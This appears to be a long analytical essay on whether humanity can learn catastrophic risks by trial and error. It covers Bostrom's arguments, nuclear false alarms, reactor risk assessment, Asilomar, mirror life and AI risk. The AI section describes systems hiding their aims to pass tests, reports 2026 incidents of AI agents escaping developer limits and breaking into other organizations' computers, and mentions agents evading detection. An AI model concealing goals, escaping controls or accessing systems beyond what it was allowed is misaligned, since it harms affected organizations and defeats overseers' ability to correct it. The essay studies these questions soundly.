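Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, turned the fact that nobody survives an extinction to learn from it into an argument against trial and error as a way of handling the largest dangers. It has two premises:

1. People learned to handle danger from disasters that happened many times and that humanity survived.
2. After an existential catastrophe, nobody can put its lesson to use.

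People have to foresee existential disasters and pay to prevent them. They cannot manage these risks by waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it.

Bostrom's examples for the first premise include poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and both world wars. Humanity recovered from all of them, and they shaped its attitudes to risk. He thinks that before the mid-twentieth century, the only significant existential risk was probably a huge asteroid or comet, which people could have done nothing about.

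The second premise obviously holds if everyone dies, but it also holds if people survive and permanently lose their prospects. Under a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, people might understand exactly how it came to power and still be unable to use that knowledge.

People might neglect such dangers even if they foresaw them. Bostrom points out that nobody has ever witnessed an existential catastrophe, so fear is a poor guide to how serious the risk is. Preventing one is also a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits no matter who pays. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people built a defense against asteroids, it would pay the whole cost but get about 5 percent of the benefit. American drivers had much the same reason not to buy catalytic converters before the law required them.

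Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also calls for foresight rather than trial and error, and stresses that humanity has to avoid such a catastrophe throughout its future. Even if the risk stayed as low as 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a catastrophe within 10,000 years would be 63 percent. To last much longer than that, humanity would have to keep reducing the risk.

The first premise describes most of history well, but there are exceptions. The first limits on CFCs and the pause in some genetic engineering both came before anyone had observed any harm. Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the atomic bomb test of 1945. Some scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, so they relied on calculations. Igniting the atmosphere this way turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test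 as a risk because people have to decide based on what they know at the time. These cases show that people can act on theory before a disaster, though they have had far less practice at that than at responding after one.

### Survivors and smaller failures

Bostrom's argument does not strictly apply to a global catastrophe, because the survivors can learn from it. The Black Death killed tens of millions of people in Europe, at least a third of the population, in about five years. Europeans later learned by trial and error how to limit the spread of plague. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travelers from infected places for a month before letting them in, and other ports developed the practice into quarantine.

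Learning this way is possible, but the argument against it is that the harm is too great. This argument is weaker than Bostrom's, since someone can reply that a technology's benefits justify a small risk of that harm. But it applies to many more disasters, including some that are probably much more likely than extinction.

Survivors may also forget. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that trial and error works well only while people still vividly remember the harm. He did not think Covid-19 threatened humanity's existence, and it was much less deadly than the 1918 flu, yet governments handled it badly. Hardly anyone alive in 2020 remembered 1918. People can survive a once-a-century disaster and still learn little from it, because each generation has to prepare for something it has never seen.

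It may also be impossible to know in advance whether a disaster would leave a second chance. Bostrom notes that some people might survive a nuclear war, but civilization could then collapse, and nobody knows whether they could rebuild it.

Nobody can learn from extinction, but people may be able to learn from a milder event with the same cause. Bostrom accepts this for asteroids, since small impacts help astronomers estimate how often large ones happen. He adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

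Another difficulty is that publishing what an accident revealed can help people who want to cause harm. When investigators published the cause of the Comet crashes, they helped other manufacturers without giving anyone a weapon. But in Australia, researchers who wanted to control pests by making mice infertile altered the mousepox virus and accidentally produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The researchers published their result, as scientists normally do. It was a useful warning, but anyone who wanted to make smallpox deadlier could also learn from it where to start.

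### Nuclear false alarms

Nuclear weapons are the best available test of how much people can learn from near misses, because nuclear-armed states have had several false alarms but no nuclear war.

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked with the radar stations and satellites and found no missiles. Someone had been running a test scenario on a computer connected to the live warning system. The military then built a separate site for such tests.

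The next false alarm, seven months later, had a different cause, so the separate site did not prevent it. The headquarters constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same form as a real warning, with a zero where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a computer chip failed and replaced some zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines before officers realized that the numbers made no sense. Engineers then changed the test messages and added better checks for errors.

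On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five missiles were approaching from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Engineers later had the system compare its readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit. A different report from Petrov would not necessarily have started a war, since Soviet commanders would also have looked for confirmation from ground radar.

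Another alarm came in January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from the Norwegian coast and could not rule out an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on for what may have been the first time in an emergency. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crew. As a remedy, the American and Russian presidents agreed in 2000 to set up a joint center in Moscow to share information about launches, but it never opened.

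These cases show people using ordinary trial and error to fix parts of the system. They noticed each failure within minutes, found its cause and, except perhaps in 1995, corrected it. But they could not learn how likely a false alarm is to start a war. In aviation, crashes show investigators which kinds of near miss are most dangerous. No false alarm has led to a nuclear war, so investigators have no such case to compare the near misses with.

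Suppose there have been 20 serious false alarms. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war, the chance of getting through all of them was 98 percent. If each had a 1 in 20 chance, it was still 36 percent. Each alarm would be 50 times as likely to start a war in the second case, but peace would not be surprising in either.

The years since Nagasaki are weak evidence for the same reason. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 44 percent. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be 92 percent. The record therefore favors the lower risk by only about two to one. Over the next century, however, the chance of nuclear war would be 63 percent at the higher risk and about 10 percent at the lower one.

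None of this shows that the risk is high. Leaders may have become more careful after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct line, and the officers who doubted the warnings on their screens may have been doing what they were trained to do. But 81 years without a nuclear war are not enough to show that the system is safe, so anyone who believes it is safe needs to explain why.

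### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) later described a danger that people might survive and understand but still be unable to stop. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

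The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and it later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom's main example changes this fact of physics so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments would have had strong reason to act, but they could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom thinks that even a fairly good outcome would have involved abandoned cities and constant police raids.

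The general hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that almost everyone opposes, and the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom counts a disaster as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

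The few people with destructive motives matter more as a weapon becomes easier to get. Suppose that in any year, one in a million of the people able to build such a weapon would use it. If only 100 people could build it, there would be about one attack every 10,000 years. If ten million could, there would be about ten attacks a year, even if people were no more inclined to do harm.

Bostrom's first argument is about extinction, which leaves no one to learn from the disaster. The hypothesis also includes disasters that people survive and understand but can't prevent from happening again. After the first glass-and-battery bomb exploded, investigators would know the cause and many people would survive to hear about it, but nobody could prevent more explosions.

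Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also thinks that better policing and international government, or a new defensive technology, might protect a vulnerable world.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes a similar idea, "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. None is known today. Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one eventually under present institutions, but he admits that this rests largely on intuition, and that economists tend to have different intuitions from physicists. The risk is hard to judge, partly because the people best able to describe a plausible recipe have good reason not to publish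 it.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. This is a fair reply to anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker against the hypothesis itself, because a single invention could make a large difference without any earlier trend. For example, statistics on explosives up to 1944 would not have predicted the damage that one atomic bomb did to Hiroshima in 1945.

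### Can protection arrive in time?

David Deutsch, from whom Crawford took the idea that solutions create new problems, thinks the urn is misleading. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joseph Walker, he argued that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because the more people know, the better they can cope with dangers they have not foreseen. A disease that would destroy one society may be harmless to another that has the right vaccine. He considers fundamental science especially valuable because it can help against dangers nobody had in mind when funding it.

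Deutsch also used history to argue against Bostrom. Every other human species is extinct, and earlier civilizations collapsed when a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation could have saved them. He said none of them was destroyed by creating too much scientific knowledge. He concluded that people should draw balls faster, and that drastic controls would stop them from finding the knowledge they need to survive.

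Bostrom agrees with Deutsch that no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with its own invention. Deutsch takes this as evidence that knowledge protects people, while Bostrom attributes it to luck. Most of history cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody before 1945 had a weapon that could have destroyed civilization in an afternoon. Ancient farmers who died of drought needed more knowledge, but their deaths reveal little about what happens to people who know how to build hydrogen bombs.

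Deutsch's main argument does not depend on that record. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told the science writer John Horgan that he believes all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics can permanently prevent people from creating the knowledge they lack. Even if he is right, it follows only that a defense is possible, not that people will find it before the weapon is used. Deutsch accepts part of this worry, since he thinks the world is doing too little to prepare for artificial pandemics.

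In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) tried to show that faster progress can be safer even if the urn contains black balls. He assumed that the urn also holds an antidote to every dangerous technology, so the danger comes from drawing a technology before its antidote.

In that case, drawing more balls at once helps. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two come out together 44 percent of the time, and the black ball comes first only 28 percent of the time.

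Faster technological progress can also reduce the risk. Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 30. People would be exposed for 20 years, and at a risk of 2 percent a year the chance of disaster would be 33 percent. If all technology developed twice as fast, the two would arrive after 5 and 15 years, leaving people exposed for only 10 years and lowering the chance of disaster to 18 percent.

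Both results depend on the assumption about antidotes, which Tabarrok considers almost certain given how many useful technologies there are. Nielsen thinks some recipes for ruin may be so hard to defend against that the only protection is never to discover them. Antidotes also have to be distributed once they are invented. A vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter a virus that a terrorist needs to release only once, and faster research does not necessarily speed up the building of clinics. The calculation about speed also assumes that risk builds up steadily over the years of exposure. If the danger lies mostly in the first use of a technology, shortening the wait for an antidote does little good.

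Tabarrok is more persuasive about the dangers of control. He points out that states caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people. A world government able to watch everyone could commit such crimes with nobody outside to stop it, and would have reason to crush its opponents to stay in power. If its rule became permanent, that would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

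Narrower controls can also backfire. Tabarrok's example is laser enrichment, a potentially cheaper way to make nuclear fuel or bomb material. An international ban could slow peaceful use more than weapons use, because companies that wanted the technology for power stations would obey the ban, while a government that wanted bombs might not.

Bostrom argued that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and world government, to be weighed against others. He did not recommend a surveillance state all things considered. Tabarrok shows that some of the reasons against such measures are strong, but he does not show that the world is safe without them. The world could face a black ball and have no acceptable way to control it.

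### What Crawford concedes

Crawford accepts the core of Bostrom's first argument. The policy analyst Adam Thierer recommended Wildavsky's books in a comment on the draft of Crawford's essay on safety. Crawford replied that he largely agreed with Wildavsky's approach but saw one problem with it: people must avoid errors when the risk is catastrophic, and they cannot learn or recover from one when the risk is existential. In general, he wrote, the worse the risk, the more careful analysis and planning people need before they start.

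This concession limits Crawford's third premise, that the process behind past gains in safety will also work on future hazards. The record of roads, medicine, factories and aircraft still fully supports the premise for hazards that kill people in numbers society can bear. But that process is not available for hazards that could end civilization, so Crawford has to rely on foresight instead. Engineers and doctors used foresight in the past too, as the drug tests of the 1950s show, but when their predictions were wrong, they nearly always found out from the failures that followed.

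The long fall in everyday deaths is not much evidence of how well people would do if they couldn't learn from earlier disasters. Foresight alone has succeeded only a few times, as with the early limits on CFCs, and some of those successes involved luck.

Crawford may still be right that safety is no general reason to slow progress, since most inventions could not cause destruction on that scale. But the safety record no longer gives him a reason to reject delaying the few that could. Someone has to decide which inventions those are, and people now disagree most sharply about whether artificial intelligence is one of them.

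### Artificial intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the no-second-chance argument to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can recover from mistakes with systems too weak to overpower humanity, but will eventually switch on one that is strong enough. If that system has the wrong goals, they say, nobody will be able to turn it off and try again, so developers have to succeed the first time.

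They expect experience with weak systems to be a poor guide to that attempt. A weak system that would harm people if it could may behave well only because it can't get away with harming them, so its good behavior doesn't show what a stronger one would do. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test at length on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. They propose an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

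The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not expect such a moment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even when AI improves quickly in the laboratory, companies and governments take years or decades to adopt it, especially where errors can kill. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If it followed instructions too literally, it would fail at this earlier stage, and people would correct it or stop using it. Like Wildavsky, they favor policies that make society resilient.

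The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar prediction in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded in late 2023. He expected people to discover the real safety problems as they built particular systems and saw the harm those systems did. Deutsch agreed about ordinary AI but made an exception for artificial general intelligence, a system able to think as creatively as a person. He thought that would be a wholly different kind of technology, and at the time he saw no sign of it. He also doubted that such a system could improve itself explosively, because better hardware requires experiments, which take time however fast the system thinks.

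Gradual adoption protects well against an incompetent system, because its mistakes will show. It protects less well against a competent system that conceals its aims, because that system would pass the early tests. It also offers little protection inside the companies that develop AI, which use their most capable models long before a hospital or a bank does. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, however, depends on a fairly sharp break between systems that people can correct and systems that they cannot. If abilities grow in small steps, each system will closely resemble the last, as airliners do, and more of what developers learn will carry over.

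In 2026, AI agents escaped the limits their developers had set and broke into other organizations' computers. The developers paused some of their work and tightened their controls. The incidents met most of the conditions for learning from failure. The damage was limited, investigators could study what the agents had done, and the developers had the power and a strong reason to change their methods. To that extent, the incidents support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that failures will appear while they are still small. But these incidents happened before the agents were in wide use, so slow adoption did not prevent them.

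The behavior of the next systems will be evidence of whether anyone has learned the right lesson. If more capable agents break their limits less often per hour of use, the corrections are probably working, though the measured rate would also fall if the agents had only become better at avoiding detection. Aviation never had to solve this problem, because a cracked window frame does not try to evade inspection.

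## Making things safe before experience

Crawford writes that people are "far more proactive about safety now than in the past", and they will have to rely on foresight wherever waiting to learn from a disaster would be too dangerous. His examples, such as the long testing of driverless cars and AI companies' checks on new models, show that people now try harder to predict harm, but not how often their predictions are right. In nuclear power, engineers estimated the chance of a meltdown in water-cooled power reactors before one had happened, and reactors have since run long enough to check some of the estimates.

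### Preparing for accidents that have not happened

Engineers can test a design by breaking it on purpose. Underwriters Laboratories built a furnace that heated a building column while a hydraulic ram pressed down on it with the weight of many stories. Before that, engineers could see how a column behaved in a severe fire only when a building burned. They also add a safety margin for what the tests miss. An airliner's wing must hold one and a half times the heaviest load engineers expect in service. In 2006 a test wing of the Airbus A380 broke slightly below that limit, and Airbus strengthened the design before the plane carried passengers.

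Small trials limit the harm when a prediction fails. In 2006 a new antibody drug that had looked safe in monkeys made six volunteers in London critically ill, but no patients had taken it yet.

Reactors have several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public, including metal rods that seal in the fuel, emergency pumps that cool it and a nearly airtight containment building. Containment needs less foresight than the other methods, because a strong building can hold in radioactivity no matter what made the fuel melt. But in 1966 American experts realized that the fuel in new, larger reactors might melt through its steel vessel and breach the building too, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) by Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. Regulators could no longer argue that a meltdown would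 harm nobody outside the plant, so they had to argue that one was extremely unlikely, and they needed a way to calculate the odds.

### Multiplying small chances

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how often a whole system will fail from how often its parts do. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first to apply it to a full nuclear plant. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Because engineers have data on how often pumps and valves fail, they can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened.

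Suppose a pipe bursts once every 100 years, and the fuel then melts only if two barriers both fail. Each barrier fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one of every 10,000 bursts (1/100 × 1/100), and the fuel melts once in a million years.

Now suppose that one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from a flood that disables both. The flood then defeats both barriers once in 1,000 bursts. The remaining failures, 9 in 1,000 for each barrier, coincide about once in 12,000 bursts. In total, both barriers fail in about 1 in 900 bursts, eleven times as often as before, although each barrier is as reliable as it was. If every failure came from the flood, both would fail in 1 in 100 bursts and the second barrier would add nothing.

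Engineers have underestimated the risk of reactor accidents by assuming that safety systems fail independently. In 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophe by assuming that three systems would each fail once in 100 years, independently of one another (Raju 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*). The company later put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that a government adviser called this nonsense, and that other experts' estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. In 1983 the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where operators had to stop the reactor, built by another manufacturer, by hand.

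Crawford argues that the people developing a technology are best placed to foresee its dangers and should judge when it is ready. General Electric's reactors are an awkward case for this argument, because the company's engineers knew them better than anyone, but outsiders made the more sensible estimate.

In March 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

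Modern assessments allow for shared causes, but Sornette, Maillart and Kröger point out in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) that these assessments still treat each reactor separately and neglect cascading failures. Wortman, Kee and Kannan argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) that the results understate the risk because the method can't account for links between a plant's protections and the events that test them. The tsunami, for example, both created the emergency and flooded the generators. Corrections can also lower the estimated risk. In a later study of five American plants, the NRC found kinds of failure that engineers had not properly recognized in 1975, but also new ways for operators to recover.

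### Predictions and accidents

Core damage means that a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt. The table compares predictions of how often this happens with the record up to about 2012. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

| | Reactor-years per core-damage accident | Accidents in 15,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's estimate (1975) | 20,000 | 0.75 |
| Typical later estimates | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.15 to 1.5 |
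| Areva's estimate for its EPR design | 1.4 million | 0.01 |
| Westinghouse's estimate for its AP1000 design | 2 million | 0.008 |
| Record, major accidents | 3,000 | 5 |
| Record, Raju's wider count | 1,900 | 8 |

The five major accidents are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and the meltdowns of three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. Raju adds three smaller meltdowns, two in France and one in East Germany.

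Five accidents are too few for a precise rate. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 reactor-years. The three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause, so a fairer test of a prediction counts them as one event. Even then, if Rasmussen's rate were correct, the chance of three or more events in 15,000 reactor-years would be only about 4 percent.

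But Rasmussen studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one such meltdown. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time would be about 22 percent, so the American record is compatible with his estimate. The world's reactors as a whole were clearly more dangerous than his rate implies.

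Raju concludes that the record rules out the much lower accident rates that manufacturers give for new designs, even if safety has improved rapidly. His evidence is very strong against any claim that past reactors were that safe, but weaker against the new designs, which contributed almost nothing to the record. Experience can't confirm the manufacturers' figures either, because showing that the AP1000 is as safe as Westinghouse claims would take about six million reactor-years without an accident, or 15,000 years with 400 reactors.

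The Rasmussen report was more useful for finding weak points than for its overall estimate of risk. Wellock writes that officials had expected it to confirm that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. But it found a much higher risk, mostly from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause rather than from the huge pipe break that regulators had worried about. Critics attacked its calculations and its comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected it in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core at Three Mile Island melted after a small leak and a human error, both of which the report had identified as major sources of risk.

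The report had said that it was unlikely to have overlooked an important kind of accident because its approach was systematic, but Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* noted that it seemed not to have considered the hydrogen bubble that formed in the reactor at Three Mile Island. There had also been a warning in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators made the same mistake. They caught it in time, but the crew at Three Mile Island never learned of the incident.

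American reactors seem to have become much safer after Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the risk from near misses by judging how likely each was to have ended in core damage and adding up the chances. Ten near misses with a 1 in 100 chance each, over 1,000 reactor-years, would give a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They found that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after the accident, to less than 1 in 10,000. This supports current predictions, but not independently, because the chance assigned to each near miss comes from the same kind of model. They also note that the NRC's models had left out 30 percent of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010. Engineers became much better at foreseeing accidents, but largely because an accident and many near misses had shown them what they had overlooked.

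### Nuclear power and coal

Nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal for the same amount of electricity. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007), in *The Lancet*, estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. (A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.) Modern coal plants with good filters do less harm.

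Nuclear reactors have produced about 100,000 terawatt-hours of electricity. A United Nations group estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Japan attributes about 2,300 deaths, mostly of old and sick people, to the evacuation around Fukushima. Together, these deaths come to about 0.06 per terawatt-hour. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, two British radiation scientists, put Chernobyl's eventual worldwide toll at 30,000 to 60,000. Even at 60,000, the rate would be about 0.6, a fortieth of coal's.

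Nuclear power can be much safer than coal even if engineers badly underestimated how often reactors melt down. A large reactor produces about 7.5 terawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from coal would kill about 185 people a year at the European death rate. A single reactor has a core-damage accident about once every 3,000 years on average, and over that time coal would kill more than half a million people. An average meltdown would have to kill that many people for nuclear power to be as deadly as coal.

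Meltdowns do much more damage to property than to life. Wheatley and colleagues put the average cost to society at around $100 billion per meltdown. If a reactor has one every 10,000 years, that comes to about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the harm from fossil fuels. At the historical rate, it comes to about 0.3 cents. But no average is very reliable when a few accidents cause most of the damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) covers 174 accidents since 1946, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of their damage. In Sornette and colleagues' data, an accident ten times as costly is only about five times as rare. They estimate that older risk studies underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar accidents by a factor of about a hundred.

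### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better calculations would not solve the problem, because some systems will have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are *complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so most of its problems can wait.

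Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. Cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, but a control room light suggested that the valve had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so operators cut back the emergency pumps. Perrow argued that they acted reasonably on what they could see. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and restrict recombinant DNA research, but thought flying was worth keeping and improving.

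Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, replied with studies of what they called *high-reliability organizations*. On American aircraft carriers, planes land about a minute apart on a moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited constant training, crews who check one another's work, and a rule that even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Officers also praise people who report their own mistakes.

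The researchers in these studies chose organizations that had already succeeded, but others may have had the same habits and failed. Carrier crews also practice landings thousands of times, so their reliability depends on experience that nobody has with a new technology.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because he did not say how often accidents should happen. But the American nuclear record counts against a strict reading of it. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC estimated the rate of core damage between 1969 and 1979 at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, American reactors should have had at least nine more such accidents since Three Mile Island, and they have had none. The plants remained complex, but the industry improved its training and equipment and set up an institute to share reports of mistakes, much as the Berkeley researchers would have recommended. Complex systems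 can evidently become much safer, although in this case it took an accident.

### Asilomar

Genetic engineers paused some of their work in 1974, before any accident had happened. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

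About 140 scientists met at Asilomar the following February and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms with air locks. They ruled out a few experiments and also wanted *biological containment*, the use of microbes too weak to live outside the laboratory. In 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss produced a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it could rarely find in nature. The US government turned the rules into official guidelines that year.

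Scientists still disagree about whether the danger was real. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to regard it as a mistake that held up research for no good reason. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the rules were too weak, because nobody can take back a new form of life. Experiments gradually supported Watson's view. At the end of the 1970s, researchers at the National Institutes of Health put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria in a high-security laboratory. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By then the government had begun to relax the guidelines.

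Asilomar shows that scientists can stop before anyone is hurt and later loosen the rules as they learn more, though it may not have prevented a disaster. The pause lasted about seven months, a small sacrifice if the danger had been real. But the organizers left deliberate misuse off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret program to build weapons with the same techniques.

### Mirror life

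Biologists face a similar decision about *mirror life*, organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. The amino acids in natural proteins are almost all "left-handed", and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror infection in people, animals or plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't attack mirror ones either. Some of these scientists had been trying to create a mirror cell and gave up that goal.

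Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and scientists who warned of the danger thought it would take at least ten years. One doubt is whether such bacteria could find enough food, since natural molecules have the opposite shape to theirs. The scientists replied that some nutrients have no mirror-image form and that engineers could adapt the bacteria to eat others. A small trial can't safely settle this, because an escaped organism could multiply. But researchers can test parts of the argument without making a mirror bacterium, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror proteins.

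In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at Asilomar, fifty years after the first meeting there, and then in Paris and Manchester. Most agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. These recommendations are not legally binding, and there is still disagreement about how close to a complete mirror cell researchers may go. Mirror proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery could produce them cheaply, but building it would be a large step toward a living mirror cell.

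In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when one authority decides whether to allow it. By these criteria, a ban on mirror bacteria has a reasonable chance of working. Few people want them, and making one would take years of specialized work. But no single authority decides, and the work will get easier.

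### Putting protection first

Sandberg doubts that bans can hold back a cheap, widely useful technology forever, so he favors speeding up protective technologies. He distinguishes those that make the dangerous technology safer, those that defend people against it and those that replace it. He imagines a history in which Europeans had vaccines before they crossed the oceans, so that smallpox did not devastate the Americas. A single laboratory can defeat a ban, but speeding up protection doesn't need everyone's consent, because a single funder can pay for a vaccine.

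Screening DNA orders is a current example. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to check for genes from dangerous pathogens and genes for toxins. Sandberg argues that the software has to do more than compare orders with a list. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues from several other organizations reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. The software's makers then improved it, and the updated versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers tested only on computers, so they don't know how many of the designs would have been toxic. Screening also can't catch orders placed with companies that don't use it, or DNA that customers make on their own machines. It will protect people better if it is standard before those machines are common.

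Crawford accepts the principle but finds it hard to know which technologies should come first. In his exchange with Collier, he complained that he heard far more general support for the idea than detailed analysis of particular fields. Sandberg gives good examples of this difficulty. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

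The objection is strongest for inventions with many uses, whose effects depend on how people use them. It is much weaker for DNA screening, which has almost no purpose except safety. Sandberg argues that people often disagree about whether a technology will do more good than harm, but less often about what would make it safer. Crawford partly agrees, since he praised the biologist Kevin Esvelt's proposals for making biotechnology safer as the kind of specific analysis he wanted more of.

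## Falling everyday deaths and the risk of catastrophe

The number of people who die in ordinary years can fall for decades while a catastrophe becomes more likely. Suppose an event such as an engineered pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people. Multiplying those 820 million deaths by the chance of the event gives 820,000 *expected deaths* a year, compared with about 1.2 million actual deaths a year from road crashes worldwide. Road deaths appear in the statistics every year, but there is a 95 percent chance (0.999⁵⁰) that 50 years would pass without the event.

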